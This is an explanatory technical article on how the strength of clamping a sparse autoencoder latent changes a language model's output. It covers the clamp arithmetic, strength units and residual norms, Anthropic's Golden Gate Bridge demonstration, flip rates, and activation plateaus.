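# How the strength of clamping a sparse autoencoder latent changes a language model's behaviour

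## What a latent is and what it means to clamp one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into a very large number of units, called latents, many of which respond to a recognisable subject such as a particular bridge or errors in computer code. To find out what a latent does, researchers clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model produces text, and compare the result with the model's normal output. Anthropic drew wide attention to the technique in May 2024 with a public demonstration of a version of its language model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Depending on the value, clamping the same latent can leave the text unchanged, turn it towards the latent's subject or reduce it to gibberish.

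### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one takes several. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) worked with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta whose tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el".

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the two simplest ways to choose the next token, which are to take the most probable one or to draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and the model runs again on the longer text, until a special end token is chosen. Because each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, changing one token can affect all the tokens after it.

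A language model turns input tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how these layers fit together. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP layer, which works on each position separately. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total at a given position is the residual stream, and at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the earlier layers. After the last block, a final step turns the total into one score per possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

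This additive design makes clamping possible. Anything a researcher adds to the residual stream at a middle layer stays there, where every later layer can read it, unless one of those layers writes its negative. Information also moves only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model cannot yet distinguish the two meanings because the words that distinguish them come later. An addition at one position can therefore affect that position and later ones, but not earlier ones.

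### The sparse autoencoder

A residual stream vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The individual numbers mean little because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper behind the Golden Gate Bridge work, starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents concepts as directions in this space. The second is that it fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another.

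The sparse autoencoder is a method for finding such directions. It has two parts. The encoder takes a residual stream vector x and computes one number for each latent, the latent's activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(encoderᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here encoderᵢ is latent i's encoder vector, the dot is the dot product (the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries), and bᵢ is the latent's bias, a single number. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so an activation is always zero or positive. A latent is inactive when its activation is zero.

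The decoder goes the other way and tries to rebuild x from the activations:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The vector wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and b is a constant vector. Each active latent adds its direction, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction x̂. Many papers call the latents "features", and some also use the word for the directions.

The autoencoder's training loss has one term that penalises the difference between x and x̂ and another that penalises latent activation, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from few latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The difference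 that remains, x − x̂, is called the reconstruction error, and it matters for how one clamps a latent.

Later autoencoders often replace ReLU with a variant. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Activations are still non-negative, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses Gemma Scope, includes this in its definition. Doubling wᵢ and halving fᵢ(x) would leave the reconstruction unchanged, so the size of an activation is meaningful only relative to the length of the decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues treat each direction as having length 1 and fold the original length into the activation, so an activation of 5 means that the latent contributes a vector of length 5.

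Latents come without labels, so researchers usually name one by reading the texts on which it is most active. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet had essentially all of its highest activations on references to the bridge, and some of its weaker ones on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Louapre found an Eiffel Tower latent at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Its highest recorded activation, 4.77, was on the "el" of "Eiffel" in a sentence about the landmarks of Paris. The latent was active on only about 7 in every 100,000 tokens.

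### Clamping, step by step

A label of this kind rests on correlation. Templeton and colleagues warn that a latent could respond to something consistently and still have no function in the model. To learn whether it has one, they change the latent and look at what the model does next. Their appendix on feature steering gives the procedure, and Jørgensen and Hansen write out the same operation in equations:

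1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the residual stream vector x.
2. Encode x to get the activations of all the latents, decode them to get x̂, and set aside the error, x − x̂.
3. Replace the activation of the one latent under study, fᵢ(x), with the chosen value c. Leave every other activation as it was.
4. Decode the edited activations, which gives a modified reconstruction.
5. Add the error back, unchanged, and run the remaining layers on the result.

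Templeton and colleagues clamp the latent for every input and at every token position, so the clamp acts on both the user's prompt and the text the model generates. Jørgensen and Hansen even include the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

The procedure sounds more invasive than it is. Only one term of the sum changes in step 4, from fᵢ(x) wᵢ to c wᵢ, so the modified reconstruction is x̂ + (c − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ. Adding back the error x − x̂ cancels x̂, and the vector that goes on to the later layers is

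x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ

The constant b, the other latents and the error all cancel. However poor the reconstruction, the clamp moves the residual stream only along the clamped latent's decoder direction, by the difference between the chosen value and the natural one. Saving the error ensures that clamping a latent at its natural value changes nothing. If we passed on only the reconstruction, the later layers would lose up to about a third of the variance in their input before we clamped any latent, and we could not separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the clamp.

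The size of the move varies from token to token because fᵢ(x) does. If the Eiffel Tower latent has a decoder direction of length 1 and is clamped at 10, the residual stream moves by 10 on a token where the latent's activation is 0, and by 5.23 on the token where it had reached 4.77. A clamp at 2 would move the stream by 2.77 in the opposite direction on that second token, so a positive clamp can weaken a concept where the latent's activation is above the clamp value.

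Clamping fixes the number that goes into the decoder, but the encoder might not return c if it were applied again to x′. For a latent that was already active and stays active, the second reading would be fᵢ(x) + (c − fᵢ(x)) (encoderᵢ · wᵢ), which equals c only if the dot product is exactly 1 or the clamp changed nothing. Later layers can also amplify or counteract the added vector.

### Adding instead of clamping

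Additive steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream, x′ = x + c wᵢ, without using the encoder, so the addition is the same regardless of the latent's activation. *SAEScientist-Bench* defines steering this way, and Louapre starts with it before turning to clamping.

The displacement formula shows that clamping and adding have the same effect where fᵢ(x) is zero and differ by fᵢ(x) wᵢ everywhere else. Since a typical latent is inactive on nearly all tokens, the two methods do the same thing across most ordinary text. They differ when the text is about the latent's own subject, which soon happens under steering. Once the model has begun to write about the Eiffel Tower, the latent may become active by itself. On a token where its activation is 4.77, additive steering at 10 brings the total contribution to 14.77, whereas a clamp at 10 keeps it at 10. Louapre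 gives this as one reason to expect clamping to behave better, though experimental results are mixed on whether it does.

The word "clamp" has other meanings in the literature, and the differences can change an experiment's results. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from a model, the basic clamp sets a latent to the chosen value only at positions where its activation is already above zero. This clamp can suppress or exaggerate a concept that is present in the text, but it cannot introduce one, because it does nothing where the latent is inactive. For example, it could not make a model talk about a bridge in reply to an unrelated question.

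*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping without reference to an encoder. It removes the residual stream's entire component along a steering vector v and replaces it with a fixed multiple of v. The paper cites Templeton and colleagues as earlier users of clamping, but the arithmetic is different. Anthropic's procedure subtracts only fᵢ(x) wᵢ, the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder attributes to that latent. The component along v also includes whatever the other latents, the constant b and the error contribute in that direction, which is generally not zero because decoder directions are not exactly perpendicular. On a token where the latent is inactive, Anthropic's clamp therefore subtracts nothing, while the paper's clamp may still subtract something.

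### Negative clamps

The clamp value c can also be zero or negative. Clamping a latent to zero removes its contribution on tokens where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere, so for a rare latent it has no effect on most text. A negative clamp also changes tokens where the latent is inactive. With c = −5, the residual stream shifts by −5 wᵢ on those tokens, and by more than that where the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues used large negative clamps on a latent that responds to errors in code, to see how the model would treat a program with a bug.

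No natural input can give a latent a negative activation, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. The encoder could return a positive value far above any on record for some vector, even if no text has ever produced one. The decoder can still use a negative activation and, as Templeton and colleagues note, contributes a negative multiple of the decoder direction. The resulting vector x′ may still be possible, since the residual stream can point away from wᵢ for reasons unrelated to latent i.

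### The dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots a measured behaviour against the strength of the intervention. The term comes from pharmacology, where the dose is an amount of a drug. For a clamped latent, the curve typically starts with a region where clamping has no visible effect. Above a threshold is a useful range, where the text is about the concept and still coherent. At higher strengths there is a region of breakdown, where the text degenerates into loops or gibberish. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also uses the term "dose-response" and identifies a flip point, a sweet spot and a collapse point on the curve.

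## How clamping strength is measured

Researchers who steer language models measure clamping strength in three units. Some give the clamp value as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation, which is its largest value on a reference dataset. Others give a raw coefficient, which is the length of the vector they add to the residual stream. Others divide that length by the residual norm, which is the typical length of the residual stream vector at the layer where they add the vector. The same intervention on the Eiffel Tower latent in Llama 3.1 8B has a strength of 1.8, 8.5 or 0.57 depending on the unit, so a reported strength is very hard to interpret without its unit.

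### The three units

Templeton and colleagues measure clamping strength as a multiple, k, of the latent's maximum activation, M, so a clamp sets the activation to c = kM. They take M from the autoencoder's training data and typically try values of k between −10 and 10. When k is around 100 or −100, the model usually produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. In their best-known example, they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at 10 times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

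Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) define strength in much the same way in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares ways of steering language models. They multiply a steering factor by the latent's maximum activation, and they tried 14 factors from 0.4 to 100 in their clamping experiments. This unit is appealing because a factor of 1 makes the latent as active as it was on its strongest example, and any higher factor sets it above every activation in the reference data.

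*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses raw coefficients. It scales the decoder direction to length 1 and adds c times the result at every token position, so the coefficient c is the length of the added vector. If a latent is inactive on a token, clamping it to c adds a vector of length c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the decoder norm, the length of the decoder direction. A raw clamp value therefore has the same meaning as the paper's coefficient only if the decoder direction already has length 1.

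Raw coefficients can also mislead when a researcher steers several latents together, because the vectors add up. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three latents of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, at −500 each. The three directions, each of length 1, sum to a vector of length 1.91, so the combined steering vector had a length of about 955, nearly as long as the vector from steering one latent at −1000.

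*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures strength as a fraction of the residual stream vector's norm at each token, so a strength of 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the original. The method finds its directions from labelled examples rather than a sparse autoencoder, but the unit works for any direction.

### Converting one unit into another

A clamp moves the residual stream by (c − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ. On a token where the latent is inactive, the length of that move is kM‖w‖. Dividing by the residual norm N gives the conversion:

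relative displacement = k × M × ‖w‖ / N

Where the latent is already active, kM − fᵢ(x) replaces kM in the displacement. This correction matters mostly at low strengths. A clamp at the maximum changes nothing on a token where the latent is already at its maximum, while at 10 times the maximum the correction reduces the displacement by at most a tenth.

For the Eiffel Tower latent, M is 4.77. Louapre uses directions of length 1 and takes the residual norm at layer 15 to be about 15. One maximum is therefore 4.77/15, or about 0.32, of the norm, and the other values follow from this ratio.

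| Multiple of the maximum | Raw coefficient | Fraction of the residual norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.77 | 0.32 |
| 1.8 | 8.5 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 9.54 | 0.64 |
| 4.2 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 3.2 |

The row for 8.5 shows the coefficient that scored best in Louapre's sweep. Coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish. At 10 times the maximum, the added vector would be more than three times as long as the vector it is added to.

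The last column depends on a norm of 15, which is a rule of thumb. Louapre ran the first few lines of *Moby Dick* through the model and found that the average norm at each layer is roughly equal to the layer's number. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a norm of 35 at layer 19 of the same model, where the rule would give 19. They averaged over six short prompts and included the chat-format tokens that come before the user's words. This may explain much of the gap, since in many language models the first token of a text has a far larger norm than any other, and one such token can considerably raise the average over a short prompt.

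If the norm at layer 15 were high in the same proportion, it would be about 28. Twice the maximum would then be 0.34 times the norm instead of 0.64, and 10 times the maximum would be 1.7 times the norm instead of 3.2. The conversion for this latent is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly two, but with either norm, a clamp at 10 times the maximum adds a vector longer than the original.

### Residual norms in different models

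Raw coefficients are not comparable across models because the residual norm varies so much. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran the same experiments on three models and set each model's coefficient range by its measured norm. The last two columns below are ratios calculated from their figures.

| Model | Layer | Mean residual norm | Range of coefficients | End of range as a fraction of the norm | A coefficient of 8.5 as a fraction of the norm |
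|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1577 | ±1000 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 772 | ±400 | 0.52 | 0.011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 35 | ±10 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The coefficient that made Llama talk about the Eiffel Tower would shift Gemma's residual stream by about 1 per cent of its length. A coefficient of 400, at the edge of the range for Gemma, would shift Llama's residual stream by more than 11 times its length.

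These differences make some published strengths look further apart than they are. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents of Gemma-2-9B at values from 100 to 575, in steps of 25, and picked the best value for each latent. Their values are 12 to 68 times Louapre's 8.5, but much of that gap probably reflects the larger scale of Gemma's residual stream.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives the same reason for avoiding a single coefficient. Norms vary with depth and between model families, so a fixed value could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Growth with depth is expected because every layer adds its output to the running total. The differences between families do little harm to the models themselves, because each layer in these models rescales its input to a standard size before using it. An added vector's effect on a layer therefore depends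 on its size relative to the rest of the input.

A fraction of the norm is therefore the best of the three units for comparing models, but papers that use it need to state which tokens they averaged over. On Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a mean norm of 1577 over the prompts and about 840 over the text the model generated. A coefficient of 1000 is 0.63 times the first mean and 1.19 times the second. The lower mean fits their measurements of the steered vectors much better.

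*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the addition to each token's own norm, which avoids having to choose an average. This differs from a clamp because tokens with longer vectors receive a larger push. A clamp pushes every token on which the latent is inactive by the same amount, so the displacement relative to the token's norm varies, and a single figure for it is an average.

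### Weaknesses of the maximum as a unit

A single token determines a latent's maximum activation. More text can raise the maximum but never lower it, so it tends to be higher when measured over a billion tokens than over a million. This dependence on sample size is worst for rare latents such as the Eiffel Tower latent, which would be active on only about 70 tokens in a sample of a million.

The maximum looks fairly stable for this latent. Its seven highest recorded activations range from 4.66 to 4.77, so removing the top example would hardly change it. Another latent might have one outlier far above the rest, and clamping it at twice its maximum would then be a much stronger intervention than the factor of two suggests.

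A latent's measured maximum depends on the kind of text used as well as the amount. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Yet one of the latents they clamped responds to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant, and they set it to −2 times its maximum. Real conversations with Claude might activate this latent more strongly than the training data did, in which case the maximum used as the unit is lower than the latent's true maximum.

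The maximum may sometimes come from a slightly different model. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-following version using autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

The maximum activation M also depends on the length of the decoder direction w, because longer directions go with proportionally smaller activations. The product M‖w‖ stays the same, so a multiple such as 5× produces the same displacement as long as M and w come from the same version of the autoencoder. If a researcher rescales w to length 1 but keeps the old M, the displacement will be wrong by a factor of the original ‖w‖.

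The penalty that keeps activations sparse lowers the maximum too. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the size of each activation, and they note that such penalties make autoencoders underestimate activations systematically. The effect is known as shrinkage. In the simplest case, a single latent with a direction of length 1 has to account for a component of true size a. Training then favours the activation f that minimises

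(a − f)² + λf

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. With the weight of 5 that they used, the activation would come out 2.5 too low. The size of that error depends on their units: before training, they rescaled the residual stream so that its average squared norm equals D, the number of entries in the vector, which makes the typical norm about √D.

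Gemma Scope's autoencoders instead use a penalty that depends only on how many latents are active, so it does not push activations down in this way. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer could therefore learn the same direction but have different maximum activations for it.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the source of the maximum matters. They took each latent's maximum for their main results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts sparse autoencoders and lists the texts on which each latent is most active. They then repeated the experiment with maxima from their own concept-detection dataset, which has roughly 72 passages per concept. The average steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.165 to 0.152. The score was lower at all four combinations of model and layer, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

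The change may be small because Wu and colleagues chose the best steering factor for each concept separately, from a wide range. If the new maximum for a latent was half the old one, doubling the factor would restore roughly the same push. Tuning can therefore correct for most of an error in the maximum. A researcher who uses a fixed multiple from someone else's paper doesn't get this correction, so the choice of dataset may matter more.

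### Why 10 times the maximum worked in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues got coherent text from Claude 3 Sonnet when they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation, and when they did the same with a latent for scam emails. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting for the Eiffel Tower latent was 1.8 times the maximum, and the text became incoherent well before 5 times. Louapre points out this discrepancy and calls the reason unclear. There are several possible explanations, but nobody has tested any of them directly on Claude.

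The simplest explanation is that the two interventions were about equally strong and only the unit differed. One maximum of the Eiffel Tower latent equals 0.32 of the residual norm. If one maximum of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were 0.057 of the norm, then 10 times the maximum would be 0.57 norms, the displacement that worked best in Llama. Checking this requires only the Golden Gate Bridge latent's maximum, M, and the width of the residual stream, D, because Anthropic's rescaling makes the norm about √D. But Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and it left the units off some of its plots.

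The size of the autoencoder is one reason to expect such a low ratio. A larger autoencoder often splits a concept among several latents, each covering a narrower version of it. If several related latents together represent a typical mention of the bridge, each one contributes less and has a smaller maximum activation. The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the autoencoder with 34 million latents, while those that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used on open models have between 16,000 and 65,000.

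Templeton and colleagues suspect that they usually had to go beyond the observed range because a latent is normally active together with others of similar meaning, and a clamp raises only one of them. Some of their examples fit the idea that larger dictionaries need higher multiples. In their autoencoder with 1 million latents, they clamped the latent for inner conflict at 2 times the maximum, the one for errors in code at 3 times, and those for transit infrastructure and secrecy at 5 times. They clamped the bridge and scam email latents, which come from their largest autoencoder, at 10 times.

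This seems the most plausible explanation for the gap, but the examples are weak evidence for it. The latents differ in subject as well as in origin, and the authors picked strengths that gave interesting results without reporting the lowest that would have worked. A proper test, which is possible with open models, would keep the model, layer and concept fixed and compare the best multiple across dictionaries of different sizes.

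Model size could matter partly because a wider residual stream has a longer typical vector in Anthropic's units, so a latent with the same maximum would be a smaller part of the whole. This effect alone is too weak to explain a factor of 5.6. The norm grows only with the square root of the width, so the residual stream would have to be about 31 times as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's, or about 130,000 entries per vector instead of 4,096. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from the same family, has 16,384.

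A larger model might also tolerate a larger relative displacement before its text breaks down. The closest evidence is from Wu and colleagues, who found that the average score for clamping rose from about 0.06 on Gemma-2-2B to about 0.12 on Gemma-2-9B, while the score for additive steering barely changed. But the score measures how well steering works at the best factor, so it doesn't show how high a factor each model can tolerate. The two models also had autoencoders of different sizes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of model size.

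Shrinkage would lower Anthropic's maxima and so raise its multiples, though by an unknown amount. By the simple calculation above, shrinkage alone could produce the whole factor of 5.6 only if the measured maximum were about 0.5 in Anthropic's units, which would mean shrinkage had removed 2.5 from a true value of about 3.

The difference between clamping and adding explains even less. Anthropic clamped the latent, while Louapre's sweep added a coefficient to its natural activation. Steering at layer 15 cannot alter earlier layers, so it affects the natural activation only through the text the model generates. As long as that activation stays within its usual range, it adds at most one maximum activation to the total.

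## How strong a clamp must be before behaviour changes

In their demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues mostly clamped latents at 2 to 10 times their maximum activation. Weaker interventions can also change what a model writes, but less reliably. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) steered four open models by a latent's maximum activation. The first token of the answer changed in 2 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model and how they chose the latents. At five times the maximum, it changed in 15 to 68 per cent. The threshold varies with the latent and the prompt, and depends heavily on what counts as a change.

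### Anthropic's demonstrations

Templeton and colleagues clamped latents on prompts where they would normally be inactive, so any related content in the answer had to come from the clamp. They clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation and a transit infrastructure latent to 5 times its maximum. With the transit infrastructure latent clamped, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

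Two other latents concern computer code, where answers are easier to check. One responds to functions that add numbers. The researchers showed Claude a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. With the addition latent clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

The other latent responds to errors in code. When it was clamped to 3 times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a program that had no bug. At −5 times the maximum, Claude predicted the output that a program with a misspelled variable name would have produced without the mistake. When the prompt ended with an extra marker for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, although this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

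None of these examples shows the weakest clamp that would have worked. But the paper reports that interesting results usually required clamping a latent beyond its observed range, so the threshold for a positive clamp is typically above 1 times its observed maximum. An appendix adds that the necessary strength varied from latent to latent. Both remarks are informal, since the paper does not plot behaviour against clamp strength.

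### Companion latents that stay inactive

The need to clamp a latent above its natural maximum is surprising. When ordinary text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge latent is at or below that maximum, yet the model readily continues on the subject. Templeton and colleagues suspect that stronger clamping is needed because clamping one latent does not activate the related latents that a real mention would.

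For example, this could produce a dose of 10 if a mention of the bridge activates ten related latents, and each contributes equally to the signal that later layers use to predict words about the bridge. Clamping only one of them at its natural value would then supply a tenth of the usual signal, and clamping it at 10 times that value would supply the full amount. However, the resulting residual stream vector would differ from any that a mention of the bridge would produce.

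Such companions exist. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents with decoder directions closest to the bridge latent's include some for particular places in San Francisco. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that moving the residual stream along a latent's direction affects the output more if the autoencoder uses fewer latents per token. This is some indirect support, since it would be expected if each latent in a sparser autoencoder carries more of a concept and has fewer companions, but the paper does not test that explanation. A direct test would be to raise the whole group of related latents to their natural values, with none above its maximum, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

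Even if the explanation is right, it accounts only for why the clamp strengths are so large. Missing companion latents would make each unit of strength less effective, but the effect could still rise steadily from zero. Their absence doesn't explain why a range of strengths has no visible effect.

### How often one token changes

Guo and colleagues provide the most systematic figures on low strengths. They steered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at one layer near the middle. The prompts came from eleven tasks with short, known answers, such as naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word or adding two numbers. For each latent, they took its largest activation on their 1,755 evaluation prompts, then added or subtracted 1, 2 or 5 times that amount of its decoder direction at the last token of the prompt. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the most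 probable first token of the answer changed, averaged over additions and subtractions.

The latents were chosen in two ways. The first used an importance score, which estimates how much a latent's activation helps to predict the probability of the correct answer after accounting for the latent's overlap with others. The second used a regression to select, for each task, the ten latents for which the answer's probability varied most steeply with the residual stream's component along the latent's decoder direction.

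| Model | Flip rate at 1× the maximum, latents chosen by importance score | Flip rate at 1× the maximum, latents chosen by regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 2.7% |

At 5 times the maximum, the rates for the four models ranged from 29.5 to 67.8 per cent with the importance score and from 15.2 to 33.9 per cent with the regression. The Llama figure for the importance score is based on only 23 combinations of latent and task, compared with 457 for Gemma-2-9B.

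The gap between the two columns may be due more to the unit of measurement, each latent's maximum activation, than to the latents themselves. Guo and colleagues note elsewhere that latents chosen by regression seem to be active only rarely on new prompts. A latent that is rarely active on 1,755 short prompts will probably have a low maximum there, so clamping it to that maximum would be a weak intervention. For the same reason, 5 times the maximum in this experiment could be much lower than 5 times a maximum from a web-scale dataset.

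Guo and colleagues also applied their doses differently from Anthropic. They added to the latent's natural contribution at a single token, whereas Anthropic clamped the latent to a fixed value at every token of the prompt and the answer. Their flip rate counts any change of token, even one unrelated to the latent's subject, so it measures how easily the output can be disturbed, and a flip does not show that the model has taken up the concept.

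Guo and colleagues estimated each latent's effect from the gradient, the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes for a very small push, and extended that rate in a straight line to larger pushes. They use "breakdown" to mean that the measured effect differed from this estimate by more than half the estimate's size, so a model could be past this point and still write coherent text. With the importance score, breakdown occurred in 4 to 24 per cent of combinations at 1 times the maximum and in 65 to 74 per cent at 5 times.

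In a second test, Guo and colleagues checked, for 28 combinations of model and task, whether the gradient could identify the latent with the largest effect per unit of push. It succeeded in 16 combinations at the maximum, 10 at twice the maximum and 5 at five times the maximum, while random guessing would succeed in about 3. The effect of a small push is therefore a fair guide to the effect of a push equal to the maximum, but a poor guide to the effects at the strengths Anthropic used.

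### Why the threshold depends on the measure

Clamping a latent can change token probabilities substantially before it changes the most probable token. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 per cent as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting one latent to zero raised this to 40.3 per cent, but the top-ranked answer stayed the same. Checking only that answer would miss the latent's effect.

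The measured probabilities showed no threshold, even at very low strengths. Guo and colleagues also shifted the residual stream along decoder directions by a quarter of its normal variation in each direction. The median change in the answer's probability was below 0.1 per cent, far too small to notice in text. Yet the gradient correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall in all 380 cases, and it predicted the size of the change almost exactly.

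How strong a clamp must be also depends on how the model chooses tokens. If a clamp reduces the probability of the usual token from 90 to 55 per cent, a model that always takes the most probable token will still choose it, but a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will choose a different one 45 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, adds a separate threshold.

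A weaker clamp can be enough to change a longer output. Suppose a clamp has a 5 per cent chance of changing each token, independently of the others. It would change at least one token in a 20-token answer about 64 per cent of the time, and the model would then generate every later token from a different text. A clamp that rarely changes a one-word answer can therefore change most paragraphs, even if the new paragraphs are no closer to the latent's subject.

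### Activation plateaus

Several experiments suggest that training makes models insensitive to small changes in their activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated residual stream vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities changed straight away. The region around a real vector where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

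A clamp can also be expressed as a rotation. If the added vector is at right angles to the residual stream, the tangent of the rotation angle equals the relative displacement. For the Eiffel Tower latent in Llama 3.1 8B, using the lower of the two estimates of the residual norm, the angle is about 18 degrees at the maximum activation, 30 degrees at the best strength in Louapre's sweep and 73 degrees at 10 times the maximum. A 40-degree plateau would therefore include both the natural maximum and the best strength. Since the best strength does change behaviour, the plateau is either narrower in Llama or narrower along this latent's direction than along a random one.

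There is some evidence for the second possibility. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) rotated vectors at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B along the decoder directions of 33 very active latents and along mixtures of two such directions. The plateau ended at a smaller rotation along a single latent's direction than along a mixture. Random directions showed no such difference.

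The difference was small, however. They summarised it with an exponent p, where p = 2 means no preference for single directions. If two latents are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them needs a push larger than a single latent by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

where the size of the push is the sine of the rotation angle. The average exponent for the latents was 2.28, which gives a factor of about 1.04. So the push has to be only 4 per cent larger. This also has a bearing on companion latents: spreading a push of fixed size over two unrelated latents makes it slightly less effective. If companions help, they probably do so by adding to the total push, although closely related latents may behave differently because their directions overlap.

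Differences between directions were much larger. On one measure, the most sensitive directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested were about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. Not all of these directions were latents, but given this range, it is unsurprising that Anthropic needed different clamping strengths for different latents.

Plateaus also depend on the model and the layer. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found no plateaus in untrained models, and the boundaries between plateaus became sharper with more training and in larger models. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved a vector in GPT-2 Large from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For some pairs of prompts, the output hardly changed at first, switched abruptly, then hardly changed again.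 For others, it changed steadily. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the outputs of the MLP layers fixed, but holding the attention layers fixed made little difference. The switch also became sharper with every layer between the intervention and the measurement. If clamps behave the same way, clamping at an early layer should give a more abrupt threshold than clamping at a late one.

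The measurements by Guo and colleagues may not rule out a plateau, although they show no sign of a flat stretch followed by a steep one up to 1 times the maximum. At that strength, the median effect was still within about 4 per cent of the straight-line estimate. Guo and colleagues calculated the effect by subtracting the result of a negative push from that of a positive one and halving the difference, which cancels any part of the response that is the same in both directions. If a push either way would eventually take the model off its plateau and make the usual answer less likely, this method could miss much of the change. A plateau may also have a gentle slope, in which case the gradient would predict small effects correctly until the edge.

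### From one basin to another

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe the residual stream as a set of basins, regions in which the later layers draw nearby vectors closer together. They tested what happens when a vector is pushed past the edge of its basin. On their account, a push has little effect on the model's behaviour unless it moves the vector into a neighbouring basin.

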